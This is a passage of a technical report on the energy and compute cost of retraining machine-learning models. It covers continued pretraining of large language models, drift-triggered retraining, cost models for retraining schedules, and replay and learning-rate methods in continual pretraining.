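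Continued pretraining can also be about as large as an original run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier Kimi K2 model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to the Kimi announcement. That is 18 times as many tokens as DeepSeek added to V3, and slightly more than the 14.8 trillion listed for V3 itself. Moonshot avoided repeating K2's original training, but the new training still used a lot of energy. Readers can therefore infer little about the energy used in continued pretraining unless the developer gives the number of tokens.

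Other companies can reuse a base model if its developer publishes the weights. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and continued its pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this as preparation for reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Most of the computation went into training on passages of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase with passages of 256,000 tokens and a brief round of training on specific coding tasks. The resulting model, Composer 2, builds on pretraining that Moonshot had already done in two stages, so neither stage had to be repeated.

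Cursor's results also show diminishing returns from continued pretraining. The model's loss fell by a similar amount with each doubling of the training tokens, so each further improvement of the same size takes about as many tokens as all the continued pretraining before it. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the company tried three amounts of continued pretraining, and the gains carried over to the later reinforcement learning.

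OpenAI took a mixed approach with GPT-4.1, which it released in three sizes in April 2025. Michelle Pokrass, who led post-training research for these models, discussed their origins in an interview with the investment firm Redpoint. According to TubeGraph's summary, the standard model received a "mid-train", or freshness update, while the smaller mini and nano models came from new pretraining runs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, about ten months before release.

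OpenAI probably reused the base of GPT-4o for its successor, the standard model. That would make sense, since training the small models from scratch took relatively little compute, while retraining the large one would have taken the most.

OpenAI seems to have gone more than a year between new bases for its main models, releasing GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (The Next Web, 2026) describes GPT-5.5's base as the first that OpenAI had "fully retrained" since GPT-4.5, and lists GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 in between. That description doesn't rule out substantial extra pretraining for those five models, so some of them may also have taken a lot of compute.

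The table summarises these releases. "New" means that the developer started from random weights.

| Model | Starting point | Main purpose of the new pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (standard) | Earlier OpenAI base | More recent knowledge |
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano | New | Small models |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Long documents |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Images as well as text |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Code |
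| DeepSeek-V4 | New | New design and larger model |
| GPT-5.5 | New | New base for later models |

Only one of the four continuations in the table mainly refreshed the model's knowledge, while the others added a skill. The usual argument for continual learning is that it replaces the full retraining needed to keep a model's knowledge current, but language-model developers also use it to add skills.

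Saving energy does not appear to have been the main reason for reusing base models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a commercial explanation for GPT-5. Until about 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training a better investment than extra pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining with $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pretraining with $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, and a larger pretraining run would have taken months.

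That explanation rests on estimates, since OpenAI did not publish the costs, but it suggests why one base model can support many releases. While post-training is improving quickly, a developer can get a better model without repeating pretraining.

### Why developers still start from random weights

Developers eventually replace their base models, even when they could continue pretraining the old ones. DeepSeek's V4 series is the best documented case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash, which DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which only a small part of the network processes each token. The computation needed for training depends mainly on the parameters active for each token, so the rule of thumb from the first section can use the number of active parameters instead of the total.

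| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

A new architecture limits how much of an old model a developer can reuse, because a model's weights fit the network that produced them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3, and V4-Flash has fewer than half as many, so neither could simply load V3's weights. DeepSeek also changed how information passes between the layers and how the model looks back over earlier text. Some design changes are possible partway through training. DeepSeek first trained V4 with dense attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, then switched to a sparse version that compares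 it with fewer. But the more of the design a developer changes at once, the less of the old network it can keep.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the network has a separate set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A developer who replaces the vocabulary can no longer use those weights, which the rest of the network has learned to work with. Small changes cause less trouble. For example, DeepSeek updated the tokenizer's configuration for V3.1 and still built on V3's weights.

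A developer can train an existing model further on better text, but the weights will still reflect the older text. Training from scratch lets the developer filter the entire collection and change the proportions of each kind of text. DeepSeek credits V4-Flash's performance to combined improvements in architecture, data quality and training methods. The published results do not separate their effects, so we cannot tell how well V3 would have done with further training on the better data.

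Reusing a base model saves at most the computation that went into training it, and that saving becomes a smaller share of each new run as computing budgets grow. By the rule of thumb, V3's original run took about a third as many operations as V4-Pro's, so DeepSeek would have saved only about a third of the new run even if V4-Pro could have started from V3 and kept the full benefit of its training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. At that rate, if a run occupied all of the company's chips for 100 days, the same run a year later would take 25 days.

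Developers also design models around the new hardware that will run them. OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 together with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, according to AI News (2026). These systems connect all the GPUs in a rack so that they can work on one model, which may favour a different model design than older servers did.

Between base models, developers also accumulate research that they can apply only in a new pretraining run. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-5.5 "a new base, a new pre-train" and said that about two years of research had gone into it, according to the podcast CoRecursive. A developer who keeps training an old model has to leave some such research unused.

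Training a new model from scratch can even save energy in the long run if the new model uses less energy to run. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters against 37 billion for V3.2, V4's immediate predecessor, so it needs about a third as much computation to process each token. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests of the base models, but seven points lower on the programming test BigCodeBench.

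The number of tokens at which the saving repays the pretraining is

3 × training tokens × new active parameters ÷ (old active parameters − new active parameters)

The factor of 3 is the ratio of training to inference computation per token. For Flash replacing V3.2, the formula gives a break-even point of 3 × 32 trillion × 13 ÷ 24, or about 52 trillion tokens. This counts only basic operations and leaves out development compute, post-training and the lower efficiency of chips during inference, so the break-even point could be several times higher. It could be lower for very long contexts, because Flash uses only about a tenth as much computation per token as V3.2 at a million tokens.

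A widely used model could pass that point, and continuing to train V3 would then have saved less energy in training than it added in use. A comparison of training energy alone would leave this out.

New runs also carry risks that continued training may avoid. While training V4, DeepSeek had repeated sudden jumps in the loss, which recurred even after it returned to earlier saved versions of the model. One of its remedies made training about 20% slower while active, so the company switched it on only after a jump, which kept the overall slowdown negligible. A company that discards a model's weights can still reuse its methods. DeepSeek settled its remaining choices with less work by carrying over much of the V3 design and most of the post-training procedure from V3.2.

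### What can be bounded across the industry

Calculating an industry-wide total for retraining would require the number of runs, the size of each one and the share that repeated earlier work. Published estimates of computing power lack these figures because they count all the chips a company uses, without separating retraining from inference or from the first training of a new model. They can still set rough limits for a few companies.

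Recommendation and advertising models are the most obvious place to look for retraining costs because they need frequent updates. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned chips equivalent to 2.3 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its computing power for recommendation systems. Half of the year-end total would be about 1.15 million H100s.

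OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 GW for chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, or roughly 1.1 kW per H100 equivalent. At that rate, Meta's recommendation systems would need about 1.3 GW. Running at full load all year, they would use about 11 TWh, 36 times Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used to train Grok 4.

The 11 TWh is an upper limit on the energy Meta's AI chips use each year to retrain its recommendation models. The true figure must be lower because the total includes inference, which could account for most of it. Even in 2018, a Facebook product might run its model tens of trillions of times a day. The chips also do not run at full load all year, and Meta may have moved some of them to language models in late 2025. Retraining could still use a lot of energy. If it took only a tenth of the total, it would use as much each year as training Grok 4 three or four times.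 No published measurement shows whether a tenth is too high or too low.

Google's limit is less useful because the share of its chips used for recommendation systems is unknown. Epoch AI estimates that Google operates the equivalent of about 4 million H100s, about half of which serve its cloud business. Recommendation systems share the other half with Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory.

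OpenAI's spending gives a better upper limit on the cost of retraining its language models. Its research and development computing, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, cost a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its total cloud spending that year was $16 billion, according to media reports.

Its data-centre capacity rose from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during the year. If capacity grew steadily, it averaged 1.25 GW, which would use about 11 TWh over the year at full load. If energy use was proportional to spending, research and development used about 6 TWh. If final training runs took the same share of that as in 2024, just under a tenth, they used about 0.6 TWh, twice the estimate for Grok 4.

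The 0.6 TWh estimate covers the final runs of every model OpenAI trained in the year, including post-training and new base models. Only part of that energy went to repeating earlier training, so continual learning could have saved less than the full amount in the final runs. Each step of the estimate is uncertain, and the result could easily be off by a factor of two or three. For example, energy use may not be proportional to spending, and the share of final runs may have changed.

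These limits cannot be added into a total. The Meta figure includes inference and the OpenAI figure excludes it. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and it does not fully break down the rest. The rest includes Meta's recommendation systems and thousands of smaller models at other companies, some of which may be retrained daily.

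## Deciding when to retrain and on which data

The simplest way to reduce the energy used for retraining is to skip unnecessary runs, which saves all of their energy and requires no new training method. A developer who does retrain can save energy by using less of the old data.

Many developers retrain on a fixed schedule, such as once a week, without checking whether the data have changed. The alternative is drift-triggered retraining, in which a program called a drift detector compares recent data with the training data and triggers retraining only when they differ enough. Developers also have to choose whether to train on the full history of data or on a sliding window of recent data.

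In *Retrain AI Systems Responsibly! Use Sustainable Concept Drift Adaptation Techniques* (2023), Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues argued that drift triggers and sliding windows should use less energy, but did not measure either. They also described a compromise that keeps all the old data but gives it less weight in training, which saves no energy because the computer still has to process every example. The team measured the energy use of the other options in its 2025 study of failure prediction.

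### How a drift detector works

Some detectors monitor the model's errors and signal a retraining when these increase. They need the correct answers, which arrive late in failure prediction. Other detectors check only whether the inputs have changed, so they can run as soon as new data arrive. However, they can signal a retraining the model does not need, or miss a loss of accuracy that does not show in the inputs.

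Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used the second kind, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For any value x of an input, such as the memory a computing job requests, the test calculates the share of training examples at or below x and the same share for recent examples. Its result is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 60% of the old jobs requested less than 4 GB and only 35% of the new ones did, D is at least 0.25. The detector reports drift if a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. With 10,000 values in each sample, a gap of about 0.02 is enough to count as drift at the usual 5% threshold, although such a small change might make no difference to the model.

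The researchers tried three versions of the detector. The first used all the inputs. The second used principal component analysis (PCA), which combines the inputs into fewer variables that keep 95% of the variation. The third used only the inputs with above-average importance to the model's predictions.

### Measured savings in failure prediction

The study used three public datasets. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, supplied a year of daily records from its hard drives. Alibaba and Google supplied records of computing jobs in their data centres, covering two months for Alibaba and 29 days for Google. For each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the first half of the data. They then simulated using the model on the second half, retraining it either on a fixed schedule (monthly for Backblaze, weekly for Alibaba and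 daily for Google) or only when a drift detector was triggered.

The researchers used CodeCarbon, an open-source tool, to measure the energy used by the processor, memory and graphics card, and counted the energy of the detector as well as the training. Each training run included a search for the best settings. They repeated every test 30 times, or five times for the Google data, which took the most computation.

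The accuracy measure was ROC AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-failure. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%.

On the fixed schedule, retraining on a sliding window instead of the full history saved almost 25% of the energy at best. The length of the experiment limited this saving because the window always held half of the dataset, while the full history grew from half to nearly all of it. Full-history runs therefore processed at most about 1.5 times as much data on average, which would limit the saving to about a third. A short window could save much more in a system with years of accumulated data.

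Training on only the window of recent data did not reduce accuracy much. Compared with training on the full history, it gave the same ROC AUC for Backblaze and one about a point higher for Alibaba, where the older data seem to have been unhelpful. For Google, training on the full history raised ROC AUC by up to 1.5 points but used an extra 130 to 222 kilojoules. The Google records covered the shortest period, so the model may still have needed more data.

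The table shows the energy used with a sliding window, comparing the fixed schedule with the best drift detector for each dataset.

| Dataset | Period tested | Fixed schedule (kJ) | Best detector (kJ) | Saving | Inputs the detector used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze | 6 months | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6% | Most important |
| Alibaba | 1 month | 191.3 | 106.9 | 44% | Most important |
| Google | 2 weeks | 427.0 | 393.7 | 8% | All |

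Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues round these savings to 7%, 40% and 10%. Their summary gives 40% as the saving from drift-triggered retraining, but only one of the three datasets came close to that. The Google saving is equivalent to skipping about one daily run in two weeks. All the totals include the first training run, which no detector can avoid, so the detectors saved a somewhat larger share of the energy used for retraining.

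The amounts of energy were very small. At the same rate, the Alibaba saving would total about 0.28 kWh over a year, which one of the GPUs that trained Olmo 3 would use in 26 minutes. The percentages are therefore more useful than the totals, but they depend on how often the data in a particular system change.

### How drift detectors fail

The detector used less than 4% of the combined energy for training and detection in every case, so the main risk is a wrong signal.

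On the Alibaba data, the detector that used all the inputs never found drift, so the model was never retrained. Its ROC AUC was at least four points lower than with the other methods. If only energy use had been compared, this detector would have looked like the best option.

On the Google data, the other two detectors reported drift so often that they prevented few retraining runs. Including the energy needed to run the detectors, this approach used more energy than retraining every day. The version based on the most important inputs also sometimes lowered ROC AUC by a point.

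The detector that worked best for Google missed the drift at Alibaba, and the one that worked best for Alibaba wasted energy at Google. The researchers chose the best detectors after testing all the versions on the same data, so a developer who has to choose one in advance could save less energy than the table shows. Before relying on a detector, a developer can replay a few months of past data through several of them and compare their energy use and accuracy with those of a fixed retraining schedule.

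### When discarding old data backfires

Old data can remain useful even after conditions change. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) tested models that predict an upper limit for radio interference, and measured how often the actual interference stayed within that limit. After an abrupt change, this share fell to 87% for a method that discarded its history, but only to 96% for methods that kept it. When conditions switched back and forth, the first switch reduced the share to 75% without the history and 89% with it. Both kinds of method recovered later, but the share fell again at each switch to higher interference.

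HKHLR, a German centre for high-performance computing, describes a project on forecasting industrial electricity demand. The project's researchers ran 260 experiments comparing continual-learning methods with a model they never updated and a model they monitored and retrained on new data only. The continual-learning methods were consistently more accurate over time than both. A training-data window needs to be long enough to include conditions that are likely to return, such as a full year if demand is seasonal.

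### What does not carry over to large neural networks

The percentages from the failure-prediction study apply to random forests on small tables of data, and several things would be different for a large neural network:

- **Old data are harder to discard.** A developer can cheaply rebuild a random forest on recent records because they contain most of what it needs. A language model learns its general abilities from the whole archive. In the earlier Olmo 3 example, a window containing only the new text would have a tenth as many tokens as the original run, and a model trained from scratch on it would probably be much weaker. Continuing to train the old model on the window would risk catastrophic forgetting.
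- **Less data does not always mean less energy.** If a developer trains a neural network with a fixed budget of steps, a smaller window saves energy only if the developer also cuts the budget.
- **The drift test needs columns of numbers.** Photographs and text have no equivalent of a job's memory request. A developer could compare the network's internal representations of old and new examples, but would have to run the network to get them.

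Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also found that the retraining method had almost no effect on the energy used for inference. They warn that this may not apply to other kinds of model.

Skipping a retraining run saves energy for a model of any size. Each skipped run saves more when the model is large, but a developer who updates a large model only once or twice a year has few runs to skip.

### Longer gaps between scheduled updates

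A developer can also keep a fixed schedule and retrain less often. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested this on ten models that predict retail sales, five of them neural networks. Each model learned from thousands of products at once. The data were daily sales of 28,298 items at Walmart and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. Zanotti simulated a year of use with ten retraining intervals, from one week to the whole year, and trained on the full history each time.

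Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. For most models, the error in predicted sales hardly changed on the daily data and fell on the weekly data. Errors rose by less than 5% even for models that Zanotti trained only once. Estimates of the range that sales might fall in were more sensitive to the model's age, and worsened by up to 5 or 6% on the daily data. Retailers use these ranges to decide how much spare stock to hold, so Zanotti suggests retraining monthly when ranges are needed and less often when a single predicted figure is enough.

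The neural networks saved less computing time on the daily data, where the reduction levelled off at around 50%. This may be because the measured time includes making the forecasts, which the retailer needs however rarely it retrains the model. The energy saving could differ from the saving in computing time because processors and graphics cards draw different amounts of power.

Zanotti points out that neither dataset contained strong trends or drift, which favours infrequent updates. Facebook's advertising models, by contrast, were measurably worse after a day.

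*Black-Mamba* (2026) provides similar evidence for a neural network that forecasts time series. On most real datasets, a frozen version did about as well as versions that kept updating during use. Tests found substantial drift in only two datasets, exchange rates and traffic. On artificial data with built-in drift, updating clearly helped, but updating selectively gave an average squared error only 0.3% higher than updating continuously. This supports skipping updates when new data add little, though the published comparison covers accuracy and does not report energy savings.

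### Weighing the cost of retraining against the cost of errors

A drift detector shows that the data have changed, but not whether retraining is worth its cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the two costs on the same scale:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

α = cost of one retraining ÷ cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong

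Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a month and each error costs $2. Getting every prediction wrong would cost $20,000, so if retraining costs $2,000, α is 0.1. If retraining cuts the error rate from 12% to 10%, it saves $400 a month and pays for itself after five months.

The same approach gives a quick check on whether retraining can ever be worthwhile. Let L be the largest improvement in error rate from one period's model to the next, tested on the same data. A model retrained in period t can then beat the original by at most t × L in each remaining period. Over T periods, a single retraining can pay only if

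α < L × t × (T − t + 1)

With twelve monthly periods and an improvement of at most one percentage point a month, the right-hand side peaks at 0.42, in the sixth or seventh month. Retraining might therefore be worthwhile if α is 0.1, but not if it is 0.9. Regol and colleagues prove more generally that the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. This limit is much looser, and would still allow two retrainings in this example when α is 0.9.

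The improvement from future retraining is unknown in advance, so one method forecasts it. The method fits a simple regression to the error rates of past models to predict the errors of the current model and of models not yet trained. It then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost with and without retraining. The table shows the results on a dataset of Australian electricity prices, where the model predicted whether the price would rise or fall. The best possible schedule is one chosen with full knowledge of future errors.

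| Method | Expensive retraining (α = 0.9): average retrainings | Accuracy | Total cost | Cheap retraining (α = 0.1): average retrainings | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detector (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 |
| Cost forecast | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 |
| Best possible schedule | 0.0 | 66% | 2.68 | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 |

The drift detector does not account for cost, so it retrained the model equally often at both costs, which was too often at the higher cost and too rarely at the lower one. At the higher cost, the best schedule was never to retrain and to accept 66% accuracy.

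The forecasting method had the lowest cost of the practical methods on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, flight delays, its cost was slightly higher than that of the method in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), which compares the cost of retraining with the extra errors from keeping an old model. Most of the models were small, and the study did not measure energy. The forecasts also need a record of how earlier versions performed, which a developer of large language models may not have, because each new version usually differs from the last in much more than its training data.

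The result also depends on what the developer counts as a cost. Staff time and testing can cost more than electricity, and including them leads to fewer retrainings. Putting a high price on errors leads to more retrainings, even if each retraining uses a lot of energy. A developer who wants to limit emissions could include a carbon price in the cost of each retraining.

### Predicting the cost of an update

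Any such calculation requires an estimate of the energy and carbon of the next update. For full retraining, a developer can scale from an earlier run. A warm start is harder to estimate because the number of training steps depends on how far the new data differ from the old. *Estimating Environmental Cost Throughout Model's Adaptive Life Cycle* (Sangarya, Bradford and Kim, 2024) introduces an index for this case called PreIndex. The developer runs the new data through the existing model once to compute the index, which can then be used to estimate the energy and carbon of retraining. It also correlates with how many passes over the data the retraining will need and how much the weights will change.

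The estimate takes little energy. If an update needs 30 passes over the new data, the single forward pass for the index adds about 1% to the energy use. The developer can then compare several possible updates and drop those that would use too much energy before running any.

PreIndex predicts how much computation and energy an update will use, but the developer still has to estimate how much the update will improve accuracy. A large shift in the data could make an update both energy-intensive and necessary. Kim argues in ENN's *New Method Forecasts Computation, Energy Costs for Sustainable AI Models* that planning for sustainability requires predicting the computation and energy needed for each update over the model's life.

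### When the old data cannot be kept

Some developers cannot retrain on their full data history because they no longer have it. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Bosch, a German engineering company, where models use machine data to predict when equipment needs maintenance. They note that manufacturers often cannot store historical data because of its volume, governance rules or system limits. Training only on the newest data would take little compute, but the model could forget rare faults it learned about earlier.

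Their method, ReCL, reconstructs approximate old examples from the model's own weights. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) explain the procedure in an earlier paper. It starts with random inputs and adjusts them until their combined contribution closely matches the network's current weights. This works because, under certain conditions, training leaves the weights close to a weighted sum of the contributions from individual training examples. The developer then mixes the reconstructed examples with the new data and continues training.

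The 2026 study reports large accuracy gains on public datasets and on data from Bosch's precision machining, but these do not imply that the method saves energy. The 2024 version reconstructs as many examples as there were in all earlier training data, so each pass over the combined data takes as much computation as a pass over the full history, and the reconstruction itself takes more. The method saves storage and could use less energy than full retraining if it needs far fewer passes, but that would have to be measured. Its theory also excludes networks with some common components, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

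## Updating a language model by continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, the developer usually takes a saved copy of the model, raises the learning rate, lowers it again during the run, and trains on the new text mixed with some of the old. These choices determine how much the model learns, how much it forgets and how much computation the update takes.

### Raising and lowering the learning rate

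The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In an ordinary pretraining run, it climbs to a peak during the first 1% of the steps or less, then falls slowly to about a tenth of the peak. Many developers use a cosine curve for the fall:

learning rate = lowest + ½ × (peak − lowest) × (1 + cos πs)

Here s rises from 0 to 1 as the learning rate falls. Large steps early in the run make fast progress, and small steps at the end let the loss settle.

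A finished model has therefore just been trained with very small steps. If the developer resumes at that low learning rate, the model changes slowly. This protects what it has already learned, but wastes computation when there is a lot of new text, because the model learns less from each token than it could. Raising the rate again, called re-warming, makes the model learn faster but also forget faster.

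Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, studied re-warming without replay. They took a 410-million-parameter model pretrained on the Pile, a 2020 collection of mostly English text, and continued training it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a 2023 collection from similar sources. They counted the original run as 300 billion tokens.

The new peak learning rate mattered most. The team tried the original peak, half of it and double it. Higher peaks gave a lower loss on SlimPajama and a higher loss on the Pile, so a developer can use the peak to balance learning new knowledge against retaining old knowledge. The length of the warm-up made no lasting difference, although skipping it caused a brief spike in the loss.

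Whether re-warming the learning rate is worthwhile depends on the size of the update. A model kept at a constant learning rate had the lowest loss on SlimPajama for the first 100 billion tokens. The re-warmed models later overtook it, and after 200 billion tokens even a model trained from random weights had a lower loss than the constant-rate model.

All the re-warmed models finished with a lower loss on SlimPajama than the model trained from random weights on SlimPajama alone. Earlier training on related text therefore helps a model learn new text. But this result does not show how an updated model compares with one fully retrained on both collections.

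### Choosing the share of old text

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. Their team, which largely overlapped with the earlier one, added replay to the procedure and used models of 405 million and about 10 billion parameters. They trained the models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then continued on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web pages. For comparison, they trained other models from random weights on the old and new text together.

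The team kept the length of each update fixed, so replayed text took the place of new text. With 5% replay, for example, a 300-billion-token update contained 15 billion tokens from the Pile and 285 billion from SlimPajama. The table shows the final losses for the smaller model. Before the updates, its loss on the Pile was 2.17.

| Share of old text in the update | English update: loss on old text | English update: loss on new text | German update: loss on old text | German update: loss on new text |
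|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | Not tested | Not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Full retraining | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying 1% removed about two thirds of the forgetting in the English update and about half in the German one, with almost no effect on performance on the new text. The German update needed much more replay to bring the loss on the old text close to that of full retraining, because German differs more from the Pile than SlimPajama does.

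Ibrahim and colleagues compared the updated and fully retrained models by averaging their losses on old and new text. The German update with 25% replay equalled full retraining, with an average loss of 1.75. It was better at German but worse at the old text, so a developer who cares more about the old skills would need a larger share of replay.

The 10-billion-parameter model gave similar results on the English update. With 5% replay, its average loss was 1.89, compared with 1.87 for full retraining. Its loss on the Pile was 0.07 higher, which corresponds to about 7% higher perplexity. Across 13 benchmark scores, the updated model averaged 47.7 and the retrained one 48.0.

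The scores differed sharply on one of those tests, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The updated model scored 28.8% and the retrained model 37.8%. Without MMLU, the updated model's average would have been 0.4 points higher than the retrained model's. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited amount of training data caused the gap, and note that another team later improved its model's MMLU score with the same techniques. Ibrahim and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so chance may also have contributed.

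A larger model seems to help a little. Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.23 for the larger model and by 0.27 for the smaller one.

The saving in these experiments depends on whether the developer already has a model:

- **The old model exists.** The English update takes 300 billion tokens and full retraining takes 600 billion, so updating halves the computation. The German update takes 200 billion against 500 billion, a saving of 60%.
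- **The developer has to train the old model too, and needs both versions.** The English total is 600 billion tokens with an update and 900 billion with full retraining, a saving of a third.
- **The developer has no model and needs only the final one.** Training in two stages and training on everything at once both take 600 billion tokens, so there is no saving.

### What replay adds to the computation

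A developer who wants to use all of the new text has to add the old text to it. If old text makes up a share ρ of the update, the update processes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many tokens as the new text alone. A 5% share adds about 5% to the computation, a 25% share adds a third, and a 50% share doubles it.

In the earlier example based on Olmo 3, an update with 0.6 trillion tokens of new text would use about 142 MWh without replay. It would use about 150 MWh if replay made up 5% of the training tokens, 190 MWh at 25% and 285 MWh at 50%. Full retraining on all 6.6 trillion tokens would use about 1,565 MWh. Even a large share of replay therefore preserves most of the saving when the archive is much bigger than the new text.

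Developers have used large shares of replayed data in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a model by Glorioso and colleagues that received 50 billion tokens of high-quality text with 60% replay. DeepSeek continued pretraining its V2 model on 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay, to improve its programming. The model kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend testing several shares in short trial runs, because the differences between them appear early in training. They also found that a model did poorly when trained on SlimPajama one type of source at a time, such as all the books and then all the code, so they advise mixing the sources within each update.

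### Avoiding the damage from re-warming

Some of the forgetting comes from re-warming the learning rate. When Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed the smaller model's learning rate to its original peak and trained the model on more of the Pile, its original dataset, its loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 before partly recovering. When they did the same with SlimPajama, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.35. The higher learning rate may therefore explain almost a third of the early rise in loss.

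A different schedule avoids this problem. The learning rate rises once, falls to a moderate level and stays there for as long as new text keeps arriving. Before each release, the developer copies the model and trains the copy while quickly lowering its learning rate. The next update starts from the version saved before this drop, so the learning rate does not have to be raised again.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried this schedule on three successive 100-billion-token portions of SlimPajama. The model forgot almost nothing between portions and finished with about the same loss as one whose learning rate they re-warmed each time. They tested only the 405-million-parameter model. All three portions came from the same collection, so the experiment does not show whether the schedule works when the kind of text changes.

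Gupta and colleagues found that restarting from an earlier checkpoint of an ordinary run did not help. They took the checkpoints from partway through a cosine learning-rate schedule and still re-warmed the learning rate for each one. The checkpoints learned no faster than the finished model, which suggests that the original run had not made the model harder to train.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, give further evidence for keeping a copy of the model from before the final drop in learning rate. They trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and then on a small amount of text from one domain. Using a single learning-rate schedule for both stages, with a short drop at the end, gave a much lower loss than finishing one schedule and starting another. The two-schedule method would have needed 2.8 times as much instruction-following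 text, 6.4 times as much mathematics or 9.9 times as much code to reach the same loss. They ask developers to publish this earlier copy because it would benefit anyone who continues training the model.

### Updating a model after every web crawl

Most of these experiments cover one large update, but keeping a model current takes many smaller ones. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of updates by training a model on 114 crawls from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The crawls were dated between May 2013 and July 2024, and the model received them in order.

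The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters. The first crawl supplied 110 billion tokens for the initial training. The team then spread 330 billion tokens evenly over the other 113 crawls, or about 2.9 billion tokens per update. The best method for web text overall combined two techniques:

- **Replay.** Half of the tokens in each update came from the newest crawl. The other half came from all the earlier crawls in equal parts. By the last update, each earlier crawl supplied only about 13 million tokens.
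- **A shrinking peak.** The learning rate rose and fell within every update, and its peak became lower from one update to the next.

The peak learning rates had to be much lower than in the earlier studies by Gupta and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues, which returned to about the original peak. Among the fixed peaks that Li and colleagues tested without replay, the best was a thirtieth of the initial peak. Raising it to a third of the initial peak increased perplexity on both old and current text. Li and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier studies to the size and frequency of the updates. Each of their updates was only 1 to 3% as large as the initial run, while those in the earlier studies were at least two thirds as large. A developer who uses the original peak for a small update would probably damage the model unnecessarily.

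For comparison, the team trained seven models from random weights: one on the first crawl, one every two years from January 2015 to January 2023, and one in July 2024. Each was trained on equal numbers of tokens from every crawl available at its date. The earliest used 110 billion tokens, the last used 220 billion, and all seven together used 1.16 trillion.

The table compares the methods on web pages that the team kept out of training. Each figure is the percentage by which a method's perplexity exceeded that of the July 2024 retrained model. A negative figure means the method predicted the text better than that model.

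| Method | Total tokens (billions) | Older crawls | Current crawl | Later crawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual, no replay | 440 | 8.5% | −1.1% | 15.6% |
| Continual, half replay and shrinking peak | 440 | −0.2% | 1.6% | 16.6% |
| Continual, half replay and shrinking peak | 220 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 18.6% |
| Seven retrained models | 1,160 | −0.3% | 3.8% | 17.7% |

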